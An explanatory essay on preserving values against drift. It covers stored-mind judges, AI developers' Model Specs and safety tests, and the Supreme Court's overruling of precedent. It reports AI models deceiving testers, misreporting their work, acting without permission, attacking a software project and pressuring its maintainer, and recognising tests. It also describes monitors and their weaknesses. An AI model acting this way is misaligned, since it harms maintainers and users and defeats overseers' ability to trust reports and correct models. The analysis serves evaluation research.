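Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) describes how an institution could hold on to its values for millions of years by storing entire minds and consulting them. The Last Judge would rule only once, returning a single bit and no reasons, whereas a developer could consult a stored mind on any number of cases, over any number of years, and ask it to explain each answer.

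The scheme is still hypothetical. The minds would be either software emulations of human brains, detailed enough to think as the originals did, or AI systems that had thoroughly learned the institution's values. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody can yet build an AI system that reliably holds the values its makers intended.

### An argument about feasibility

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, people could preserve very detailed values without losing information and build institutions that pursued those values faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could also defend itself against everyone else.

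"AGI and Lock-in" considers the arguments about preservation and defence solid. It is less sure that AI systems would keep the same values while learning about the world, because it can't list every possible cause of drift. The paper is most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by not changing at all.

Forethought does not recommend this scheme, and warns that permanently fixing bad values could be an existential catastrophe. But it sees some stability as useful, for instance to secure basic human rights, and suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

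On the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Michael Plant pointed out that Forethought's report relies on alignment, while people who expect AI to escape human control say alignment won't work. Finnveden replied that the report claims only that people could solve alignment with enough time and effort. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky tend to agree, but doubt that people will solve it in time.

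The institution would also face an easier problem than today's developers. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, and because it already dominated the world, it could use slow and expensive methods without losing to a rival, which today's developers can't do. A stored AI mind might help preserve values that an AI system already has, but it doesn't help developers instill those values in the first place.

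### Keeping every bit

A digital mind is a long string of 0s and 1s. The simplest way to protect it is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In the discussion of Forethought's report, a user called trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden calculated an answer using an error rate for ordinary computer memory of p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day.

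If the computer keeps three copies and resets them daily, the majority goes wrong only when two of the three flip on the same day, which has a chance of about 3p². Over a billion years, the chance of an error is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit, so about 2 million of the 8 × 10¹⁵ bits in a petabyte would be wrong. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day. The daily chance falls to about 10p³, and the chance of even one error in the petabyte over a billion years is about 0.01%.

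Voting within one computer doesn't help if an earthquake destroys the computer, so Finnveden also assumed five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and staff replace it within a day, the chance that all five fail together is about 0.04% over the same period. The institution then stores 25 bits for every bit of the mind. trammell worried that a civilisation that gave up 24/25 of its storage might lose out to competitors. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files would need this much protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

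The estimate assumes that failures are independent and that someone always supplies electricity and replaces worn-out drives. A stored mind would therefore last only as long as an institution maintained it. Forethought accepts that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could still destroy every copy.

### What a perfect copy leaves open

Perfect storage would be enough to prevent drift if an AI system kept its values in a file, separate from everything else it knew. Jim Buhler raised this possibility in the comments on Forethought's report, and Finnveden agreed that the institution would then only have to protect the file. But people's values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which change as they learn. If AI systems are similar, learning to run a port or negotiate a treaty may alter their values too, and error correction won't prevent that.

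A stored mind could also address dilemmas that a written goal leaves open. An institution founded to preserve democracy may have to decide, two centuries later, whether a person who exists as 1,000 digital copies gets one vote or 1,000. A mind that understood why the founders wanted democracy could at least try to answer. Forethought imagines that an AI mind would prepare for such questions by talking with the founders at length about difficult cases. It could also keep extensive data about them and use it to predict what they would have thought.

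### How the judges would work

When a case is unclear or the stakes are high, the institution starts one or more copies of the stored mind from its original state. It tells them what they need to know to judge the case and as little else as possible. The copies consider the case, perhaps discuss it with each other, and reach a verdict. The institution then shuts them down and uses new copies of the same original for the next case.

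Many of the things that change human values can't affect a judge like this. It doesn't grow old or go hungry, and it hasn't spent thirty years among colleagues who expect it to conform. But it still receives information about the case, which can also change its values.

Asking the judges about every decision would be far too slow, so Forethought separates interpreting the goal from checking that other systems follow the interpretation. The institution could give every AI system its own understanding of the goal and check that none strays too far, or it could have a central group of judges whose verdicts all the other systems try to follow. Forethought speculates that an institution with very complex values would prefer the central group, because it could then devote a lot of resources to getting the interpretation right, and its parts would be less likely to conflict over slightly different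 readings.

A central group also makes the other systems easier to check. A system that manages hospitals has to predict what the judges would say and intend to act accordingly. Inspectors can test the prediction by putting the same questions to the judges. If the system predicts their verdict in 97 of 100 sampled cases, it has a good model of their judgment, and it can refer uncertain cases to them. But if the judges go wrong, so does every system that follows them. To reduce this risk, Forethought suggests having several sources of interpretation and resolving disagreements among them before the rest of the institution acts.

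As a hybrid anchor, the scheme uses the stored original as the artefact and the reasoning of the informed copies as the procedure. The institution checks one against the other by comparing an informed copy with a less informed one. Since both are versions of the same mind, the comparison won't reveal a prejudice the original already had.

### Three signs of drift

A copy that has studied a case will often disagree with one that hasn't, and it usually should. Forethought gives three reasons to suspect that the informed copy's values have drifted.

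The clearest sign of drift is that an informed copy contradicts a value the original stated so plainly that any sensible listener would notice. For example, the original might have insisted that nobody should ever be punished for a relative's crime, while a copy that has spent a month studying terrorism recommends imprisoning the families of bombers. The institution can catch this by showing the recommendation to less informed copies, which still hold the original view.

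This sign can mislead if the original statement rested on a false belief. Suppose the original had said just as firmly that cooks may boil lobsters alive, because it thought lobsters felt nothing. If a copy learns that lobsters feel pain and objects to the practice, it contradicts the statement but may be applying the original's concern about pain correctly. A stored mind is more useful here than a stored list of answers, because the institution can start a fresh copy and ask it why it approved of boiling lobsters.

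An informed copy can also depart from the original's values without contradicting anything on record. Forethought's second sign is that a less informed copy, given a short but accurate summary of what the informed copy wants or how it reached its view, is confident that the informed copy has broken a rule that should never be broken. For example, after years of studying wars, a judge might recommend putting a sedative in a city's water to keep the population calm. The original would be appalled, even though it never mentioned drinking water. To check for this, the institution can have less informed copies supervise the more informed ones and question them about parts of their reasoning. It can also use limited AI systems to search for accurate summaries that would make a less informed copy object.

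The search will raise many false alarms unless something restrains it, because almost any good decision sounds terrible in some accurate but incomplete summary. "They cut the child's chest open" accurately describes heart surgery. If each accurate summary of a good verdict has an independent 0.1% chance of horrifying the less informed copy, a system that tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Forethought proposes either defining "faithful" strictly or setting a very high bar for the less informed copy to conclude that the other copy must be wrong. A high bar would let more of the subtle changes through.

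The third sign is a verdict that depends on something the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments. To check for this, the institution starts many copies and gives them the evidence in different orders and with different summaries. For example, 100 copies might have to decide whether parents may alter the genes of their embryos. Of the 50 that first hear about the diseases this would prevent, 40 approve. Of the 50 that first hear about the pressure on parents who would rather not do it, only 15 approve. The gap is much too large to be chance, and none of the copies would say the order should have mattered. The American reading test had a similar problem in 1986, when old questions in a new context produced different scores.

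Forethought would let the copies compare what they had heard, argue about it and advise on how to brief further copies. It expects this to remove much, though perhaps not all, of the arbitrariness.

Majority votes can remove most random errors. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority of 11 copies will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But 11 copies of one mind that have read the same misleading report will probably make the same mistake. Voting also works badly when there are many possible plans, because the votes may be split so widely that none gets a majority. In that case, a few systems can propose plans and the majority can approve those it considers safe.

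### Who briefs the judges

A judge that starts afresh knows nothing about a case until someone describes it, and a complicated situation can be described honestly in many ways. If the AI system proposing a plan also writes the briefing, it can influence the verdict by choosing what to leave out. Copies of the judge could advise on the briefing, as Forethought suggests, but they would also be relying on someone's description of the case. It would probably help more to have opponents of the plan write a second briefing and to treat any difference between the verdicts as a warning.

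As the world changes, the briefings have to get longer. A mind from 2040 might need years of study to follow a dispute in 2340 about whether merging two digital people kills one of them. After that study, it would no longer be quite the mind the institution stored. Its concepts of "person" and "death" may also have shifted, a kind of change Forethought considers especially hard to handle.

The institution might try to bridge the gap in stages, with a copy that has studied for one year approving a copy that has studied for five, which then approves one that has studied for twenty. But small changes could add up across the stages, as in a chain of successors. To avoid that, the original would have to judge the twenty-year copy directly, and a summary has to leave out the most in that comparison.

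Sometimes a better briefing won't help, because the original values conflict. Forethought gives the example of an institution that wants to stay in power, obey a human population and leave the population's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want the institution gone, the institution has to give up one of these aims. A stored judge could say which aim mattered most to the founders, but only if the founders had an opinion.

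### Stability by halting inquiry

The less informed judges may keep rejecting what the informed ones say, or the copies may never agree. An institution that puts avoiding drift above everything else can then stop asking them. According to Forethought, if it has to make a decision, it can pick an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. It can build weak AI systems that recognise the troublesome argument and keep the judges from encountering it again. It could go further and end all philosophical inquiry that might change its values, stop others from pursuing it, and even halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arise.

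Even incoherent values could survive this way. The institution might report centuries of perfect agreement among its judges only because they never heard a good objection. Outsiders could give that record some weight only if they knew which arguments the institution had withheld from the judges.

Forethought hopes that few institutions would choose this course. It also says that institutions that kept thinking might all arrive at similar values, even from very different starting points. If so, only those that refused to think could keep whatever values they started with.

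In the discussion of Forethought's report, Wei Dai doubted that an institution could reliably block dangerous reasoning. Dai imagined a civilisation committed to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. It wants to produce as much pleasure as possible by making "hedonium", a hypothetical material designed to generate pleasure efficiently. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a new design that would double the pleasure from the same resources. But the argument is convincing because of a flaw in reasoning that the civilisation's AI systems share, and the new design produces something else. A filter for dangerous philosophy would be unlikely to block the argument, because it looks like engineering. Committing to one exact design from the start would not be safe either, since that design may already be faulty.

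Finnveden answered that a civilisation could be unreasonably conservative. Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would advance engineering, and none would do anything resembling ethics. "This seems like a bad idea," Finnveden added. Dai objected that new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely, so it would be hard to stop one kind of progress without the other. When Riedel pointed out that the report argues mainly for feasibility, Dai replied that how much value the method sacrifices may matter more. If the only workable method sacrifices 99% of the universe's potential value, knowing that it would work is not much use.

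Finnveden agreed that it is an open question whether civilisations that do want to keep thinking would reason reliably. They could repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. Finnveden expected competent and open-minded civilisations to succeed eventually, and was more pessimistic about those attached to their current views.

Dai's example shows a limit of the test with reordered arguments. If every copy has the same flaw, they will all accept the bad argument, whatever order the arguments come in. Storing several different minds would protect better, as long as their makers hadn't trained them in the same way.

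### The response from Formation Research

Formation Research, an organisation that works on the risks of lock-in, agrees with Forethought that digital systems could keep values stable for a very long time. Its *what is lock in* builds on Finnveden's definition that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Formation requires a feature to stay constant only within stated error bounds, so the pyramids of Giza have been locked in for about 4,500 years even though some grains of sand have moved.

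To apply this to values, researchers would need a measurable proxy for them. With stored minds, the proxy could be the share of test cases on which the verdicts stay the same. Each study would have its own error bounds. For moral judgments, the choice of those bounds is as contested as the choice of an uncertainty.

*what is lock in* also describes a paradox about locking in good values. People in the past might have locked in slavery, and a society that keeps improving may never reach a point where it can safely lock anything in. The article allows a few possible exceptions, such as a permanent rule against banning criticism, which would keep every other value open to challenge. An institution that adopted this rule could not suppress philosophy to protect its judges.

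Formation has also suggested ways to break a harmful lock-in, including adding random errors to an AI system's parameters and restarting the system at intervals. A restart might loosen the system's control by returning it to goals that no longer fit the world. Forethought's scheme restarts the judges for the opposite purpose, to bring back the values the institution wants to keep.

A reader of *what is lock in* passed on the criticism that alignment work goes wrong when it assumes that human preferences are fixed and discoverable and gives ordinary people no way to seek a revision. Forethought's scheme has this problem if the founders tell the judges to consider only the founders' wishes. The founders could instead tell the judges to respect later votes. They could also begin with a moderately stable society and fix its values gradually, over centuries of reflection, which Forethought describes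 as one way lock-in might happen.

### What the institution owes its judges

"AGI and Lock-in" acknowledges that repeatedly resetting minds would raise severe ethical problems if they were human, and that AI systems may matter morally too. It doesn't resolve the question, but it notes that very different minds might be harmed by very different things, and that designers may be able to build AI systems that this treatment wouldn't harm. It also considers what unscrupulous institutions could do, since they might not care about these ethical problems.

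An emulated person woken to judge a case might learn that everyone they loved had been dead for three centuries, work for a few weeks, and then be switched off. The test with reordered arguments would put 100 copies through this for a single verdict. Some copies might refuse to judge, or spend their time trying to avoid being switched off. Forethought also points out that copies of one person could come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness.

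Engineers might be able to edit the emulation so that it cared mainly about the institution's goal, but its verdicts would then be weaker evidence of what the original person valued. An AI mind designed for the job might avoid these difficulties, but its reliability would depend on how well its makers had taught it the founders' values. After the founders died, nobody could ask them whether it had learned those values correctly.

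## Written principles and fixed tests at AI developers, 2025 and 2026

The people who decide what today's AI models should value are still around and often revise their instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave. They test new models before release, and their staff can hold back any that do badly. These practices are the closest thing in use to a hybrid anchor. However, the tests mostly check whether a model behaves as its developer currently wants, and seldom whether a revised document still matches what people wanted before the revision.

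### Two documents that their authors revise

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and a group from many departments approves the final text. Most changes start with confusing wording, unexpected behaviour, a new policy or a new product. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects to reach within three months, so at any moment its models fall short of the text in some places.

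OpenAI's public repository holds every version of its Model Spec since the second, dated February 2025, along with a sample of test prompts. This lets outsiders compare versions, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did after a large revision on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revision as a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar in philosophy but objected to some of the changes.

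OpenAI said it was retiring detailed style guidance, and the cuts included most of the text in its sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a style. Readers tend to skip changes that an author calls stylistic, so an archive of full texts protects them better than a list of changes does.

The October revision also moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. Users and developers can't override root-level rules, but users can explicitly set aside user-level ones. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the move made no practical difference because users already had that control. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the guidance on authorisation also became clearer. Still, an inspector who compared only the wording of the rules could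 miss a change in who may override them.

The Spec also contains worked examples, usually with a good answer and one or more bad ones. In a new example, a user asks GPT to order chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant. An old email in the user's account mentions a severe peanut allergy. GPT should find a restaurant and ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning the allergy is wrong, and so is adding the note without asking, because that shares private information.

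These examples resemble stored cases with answers. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones are too easy to teach a model anything about hard decisions. Easy cases can still serve as a check, because a later version that reversed one would almost certainly contain a mistake. But they would miss smaller changes, which show up first in cases where the considerations are nearly balanced.

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, was a list of principles taken partly from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and relies on Claude's judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. It discusses hypothetical situations but has no collection of paired good and bad answers, which would make it easier to tell whether a revision would change a particular verdict.

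Anthropic expects to revise the constitution and says that parts of it will probably look wrong in retrospect. It also asks current Claude models to comment on it. If a model's values have drifted, its comments could introduce the same drift into the document that shapes its successor. But Anthropic has promised to preserve nearly all the models it releases for as long as the company exists, so it can compare the successor with earlier models.

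Observers disagree about whether the two companies' approaches are converging. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the October revision as echoing Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast may have widened, because OpenAI's five values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character.

### When the model disagrees

Both companies want a model to say when it disagrees with its instructions, without working against the people in charge. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. The models should follow the Spec and legitimate instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. A new section in the October version tells GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any disagreement with a decision.

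Anthropic gives Claude somewhat more freedom to disagree. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Anthropic says it wants to hear where Claude disagrees and that Claude's disagreement could change the company's decisions. Neither company commits to amending its document after a particular kind or amount of disagreement.

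The October Spec also limits what a model may do with a prediction of what someone would want if they were wiser. GPT can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that forecast as "a decision the user has already made". In Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond, GPT should tell Fred which box holds the diamond and let him choose, whereas coherent extrapolated volition would act directly on his volition.

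OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including those in the Spec. If GPT predicts that the company will eventually drop a rule, the rule still applies until then. A model that acted on its own forecasts of moral progress would be changing the Spec without anyone's approval.

A user can't permanently bind GPT. If someone tells it not to let them order sweets and later asks for a lava cake, GPT should check first, then order the cake if the user confirms. Mowshowitz would like users to be able to bind themselves more tightly. OpenAI can likewise change any rule in its Model Spec, as long as it does so openly. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules constrains change by forcing it to be explicit. This makes bad amendments easier to notice but doesn't prevent them.

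### Scoring models against a changing text

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models followed the Spec more closely than older ones. OpenAI believes most of this improvement is real, but says a small part comes from scoring older models against newer policies. The company had included a similar caution with its first results, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

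In a hypothetical example, a test has 100 scenarios, and an amendment reverses the correct answer in 10 of them. Both models answer 81 of the 90 unchanged scenarios correctly. On the 10 changed ones, each model gives 9 answers that are correct under the rules it was trained on and 1 that is correct under the other rules.

| | Score under the old rules | Score under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 82 |
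| New model | 82 | 90 |

A developer will report a gain of 8 points using only the new rules, or a loss of 8 using only the old ones, even though both models follow their own rules equally well. Scoring both models under both versions, as in the table, separates a change in obedience from a change in the rules. OpenAI's archive would allow this for any version since February 2025.

This still leaves open whether the new rules are better. OpenAI came closest to testing that in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the text and that, where they did not, the company adopted changes based on their recorded judgments. The responses are public, so anyone could also compare them with the October 2026 version. If people had agreed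 with a rule in 2025 and their answers conflicted with its replacement, OpenAI would at least have to explain why it had changed the rule.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that was supposed to handle complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

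The other problem was that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission, and in some cases used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a difficult balance, because training a model to persist despite obstacles can also teach it to override limits that people set on purpose.

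OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and made the decision. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. The accounts published at the time don't give the scores, the number of test cases or the standard required to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September for an earlier model, describes the kinds of tests the company runs, including whether a model obeys warnings, declines to exploit a honeypot (a planted opportunity to misbehave) and avoids deception when a search tool is broken. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested that model.

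The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a commercially important release. It is less clear whether OpenAI applies a stable standard. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports.

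OpenAI had held back one model partly because it reported its work badly, and then released two that had become worse at one aspect of reporting. The problem may have been much milder in the later models, which could justify the different decisions. Outsiders can't check this without the scores and the pass mark. By contrast, anyone could compare the two public texts and see that the metrologists had departed from their own conditions for redefining the kilogram.

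The choice of GPT-6 Astra as the baseline also matters. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain, the outside code that a program relies on. A successor that matches GPT-6 Astra may therefore still be worse than GPT-5.5. This is how small changes add up in a chain of successors. OpenAI could also compare new models with GPT-5.5. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October but kept it available to software developers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

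### Tests that models recognise

A test can lose its value without changing, unlike the metal kilogram standards, which became lighter with wear. This can happen when models train on the test. OpenAI publishes some of its test prompts, which lets outsiders check its work, but the prompts can then end up in later models' training data. Held-out cases, like the secret questions in the American reading test, avoid this problem.

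Secrecy doesn't help if a model can tell that it is being tested. A model may recognise a staged scenario because it is too tidy or contains an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without mentioning it.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test that went wrong in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested.

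Those two results are hard to separate. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it takes the situation to be real, and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured attack rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 60% of them, the measured rate falls to 9.2%, even though the successor is just as dangerous in real use.

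Testers can't rule out recognition by looking only at the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, because it may recognise one without saying so. OpenAI also tried a more realistic test with GPT-6 Astra, simulating how people inside the company use Codex, its coding tool. This should be harder to recognise. But people's work changes, so the simulation has to change too if it is to stay realistic, and that makes its results harder to compare from year to year.

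The October Spec addresses test recognition with a root-level rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. Mowshowitz wondered why the rule covers only side effects. A model that perfectly followed a broader version would behave the same whether or not it recognised a test. A developer could check this by running the same task in an obvious test and in a well-disguised one and comparing the model's behaviour.

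In the institute's replay, Claude Mythos 5 did not attack less when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when the institute asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. A stored set of moral questions could have missed the danger, because the model often gave the right answer and then acted against it. A hybrid anchor for AI systems that act on their own would need stored records of what they should do as well as what they should say.

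### Graders who change their criteria

People's standards can also change while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine professionals who used a tool for building automatic graders of language model output. They needed criteria to grade the output, but reading it led them to add new criteria and reinterpret old ones. The researchers called this criteria drift and concluded that people can't fully settle their criteria before seeing a model's output.

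This was a small study of 2024 models, but better models don't remove the cause, because they bring new kinds of behaviour for people to judge. OpenAI described something similar in 2026. When training teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, the company treats the conflict as a serious bug and may fix it by changing either the model or the Spec.

Changing the Spec may be the right choice if the model's behaviour reveals a case that nobody had thought of. It can also lower the standard to whatever the model already does. Suppose a rule says an assistant must ask before deleting a file. A new model deletes temporary files without asking, reviewers find this convenient, and they amend the rule to allow it. A later model treats a user's old drafts as temporary and deletes them without asking. The reviewers were reasonable to amend the rule, but they formed their opinion by looking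 at the behaviour they were supposed to judge.

As a safeguard, the developer can have people regrade some of the old answers under the new criteria, without telling them which model wrote each one. Suppose they reverse 6 of 50 old grades, when the same people normally reverse only 1 of 50 under unchanged criteria. Most of the reversals then come from the new criteria, and the developer can review those cases to judge whether the new grades are better. To do this, the developer has to keep the original answers, grades and reasons even after it stops using them.

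### An automated alarm

*Moral Anchor System*, a paper from October 2025, proposes a system that automatically detects drift in an AI agent's values. The system continuously estimates those values with Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence comes in, and a neural network designed for sequences forecasts how they will change. If the forecast looks bad, human overseers can intervene. Human feedback on false alarms helps to adjust the system.

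The paper reports a detection accuracy of 85%, a false positive rate of 8% after adjustment, and a response time below 20 milliseconds. These figures come from simulated agents with misaligned goals that the experimenters had built in, so they knew which agents had drifted and could count the system's mistakes. Nobody has that information about a real model, and a change that looks like drift may be moral learning.

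The false alarms would also be a serious problem if real drift is rare. Suppose the system checks 100,000 actions, 100 of which involve drift, and detects 85 of those. At a false positive rate of 8%, it would raise 7,992 false alarms about the other 99,900 actions, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. People investigating them would soon stop paying attention. The experiments show that the software can detect the kind of drift its makers simulated, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a large language model.

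### Models that keep learning after release

All these tests rely on the model people use being the same one the developer tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this would no longer hold if models kept learning from their users. Developers now freeze a model before testing it, and its parameters don't change in use. When ChatGPT remembers a user's name, it looks up a stored note, which the user can delete. With continual learning, conversations would change the parameters themselves, and nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson.

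The Oxford article illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less. Its original test results then no longer describe it, even though nobody attacked it or decided to relax its rules. Testing it constantly may not help, because CodeBot could learn from the tests too and become better at passing them without becoming safer.

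Another idea in the article is to monitor the model's internal workings. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that make CodeBot refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update whether those features were still present, and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. The tools for this don't exist yet. The features could also survive while the model learned a way around them, so developers would still have to test its behaviour.

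As of January 2026, the most advanced models did not yet use continual learning at scale, and the article's author thought this was still fairly far off. One precaution the article suggests is a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state before someone has to test it again. Developers would have to keep comparing the model with that tested state, because comparing each month's model only with the previous month's would miss a slow decline, just as comparing each successor only with its predecessor does.

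## Courts: a fixed text, stored decisions and rules for overruling them

AI developers can rewrite their principles whenever they like, but a constitutional court can't change the constitution's text. It also normally follows its own past decisions, though it can overrule them. If a court is seen as a hybrid anchor, the text and past decisions are its stored artefacts. In its procedure, judges hear both sides of a new case, vote and publish their reasons. The US Supreme Court has worked this way for more than two centuries, so there is a long record of what happens when judges decide that a past decision was wrong.

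### When a court overrules itself

A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later ones. Under *stare decisis* (Latin for "to stand by things decided"), lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's precedents, and the Supreme Court usually follows them too. The principle makes a difference only when judges dislike the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares judging with AI alignment, quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote that precedent requires judges sometimes "to follow decisions they do not agree with".

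The Court has named several things to consider before it overrules a decision. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the justices asked:

- whether the old decision's rule is workable, meaning that courts can apply it consistently
- whether the facts have changed, or people's understanding of them
- whether later decisions have left it out of step with the rest of the law
- how much people have relied on it in planning their lives.

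In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court also considered how well reasoned the old decision was. The justices have never agreed on how much each factor counts, and they have no numerical test like the metrologists' normalised error, which has a threshold of 1.

Judges can also distinguish a precedent, which means finding a relevant difference between the old case and the new one. The old decision stays in force but applies to fewer cases. If judges keep doing this, they can leave a precedent applying to almost no cases without admitting that it was wrong.

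### From Plessy to Brown

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids any state to deny people "the equal protection of the laws". In 1890, Louisiana required railways to seat black and white passengers in separate but equal carriages. Homer Plessy, who had one black great-grandparent, sat in a white carriage to challenge the law. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), seven justices ruled against him, holding that the amendment required legal equality but not social mixing. The majority added that if black people took separation as a mark of inferiority, that was only their own interpretation. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, answered that everybody knew the law was meant to keep black people away from white passengers.

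The Court had now stored a narrow reading of equality alongside the text. The text didn't change over the next 58 years, but the Court began to distinguish *Plessy*. In 1950 it ordered the University of Texas to admit a black student to its law school, because the new law school the state had set up for black students couldn't match its reputation and contacts.

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), all nine justices held that segregated public schools are inherently unequal. They had asked the lawyers what the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment thought about schools and found the historical evidence inconclusive. They relied instead on how important public education had become, and on psychological evidence that segregation made black children feel inferior.

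Almost all legal theorists today accept the result in *Brown*, but they justify it in different ways. One justification is that the facts, or at least people's knowledge of them, had changed. The justices in *Casey* took this view, though they also said *Plessy* was wrong the day it was decided. *Plessy* depended on the factual claim that separation did not in itself degrade anyone, and by 1954 the Court could see that this was false. The weakness of this account is that it makes equality depend on psychological evidence. Some of the studies were small and open to criticism, and few people would bring segregation back if a better study found no harm.

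Originalists, who hold that the text keeps the meaning it had when people adopted it, argue that *Plessy* misread the amendment. The legal scholar Michael McConnell defended this view in 1995 with evidence that majorities in Congress voted for school desegregation in the early 1870s. But the Congress that proposed the amendment paid for segregated schools in Washington.

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, offered a theory of overruling that doesn't depend on new facts or a particular history. As Caputo explains it, a judge first discards any principle that fails to fit most of the important precedents, then chooses the remaining principle that shows the community's law in the best moral light. Because a principle doesn't have to fit every precedent, a judge in 1954 could treat *Plessy* as a mistake and keep the principle of equal citizenship that explained many of the other precedents.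 This resembles a hybrid anchor because the stored cases limit which principles the judge can choose, and moral argument decides among them. One worry is that judges with different moral views will disagree about which precedents were mistakes.

Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar Caputo discusses, distrusts general theories of this kind. He thinks judges reason mainly by analogy from one case to the next, and that people can agree about a case without agreeing why. *Brown* fits this description fairly well, since the Court reasoned by analogy from law schools to primary schools, and nine justices with different philosophies signed one short opinion.

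These theories lead to the same result in 1954 but not in 1897. If judges may overrule only when facts change, a decision that is plainly wrong on its first day must stand until they do. If judges may overrule any decision they now think is wrong, precedent gives little protection against a bad new majority.

The Court was also slow to enforce its correction. In 1955 it told the states to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", but by the 1963–64 school year only about 1% of black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The delay kept children in segregated schools for years, whereas a gradual correction to the kilogram affects hardly anyone.

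### Dobbs: the same factors on both sides

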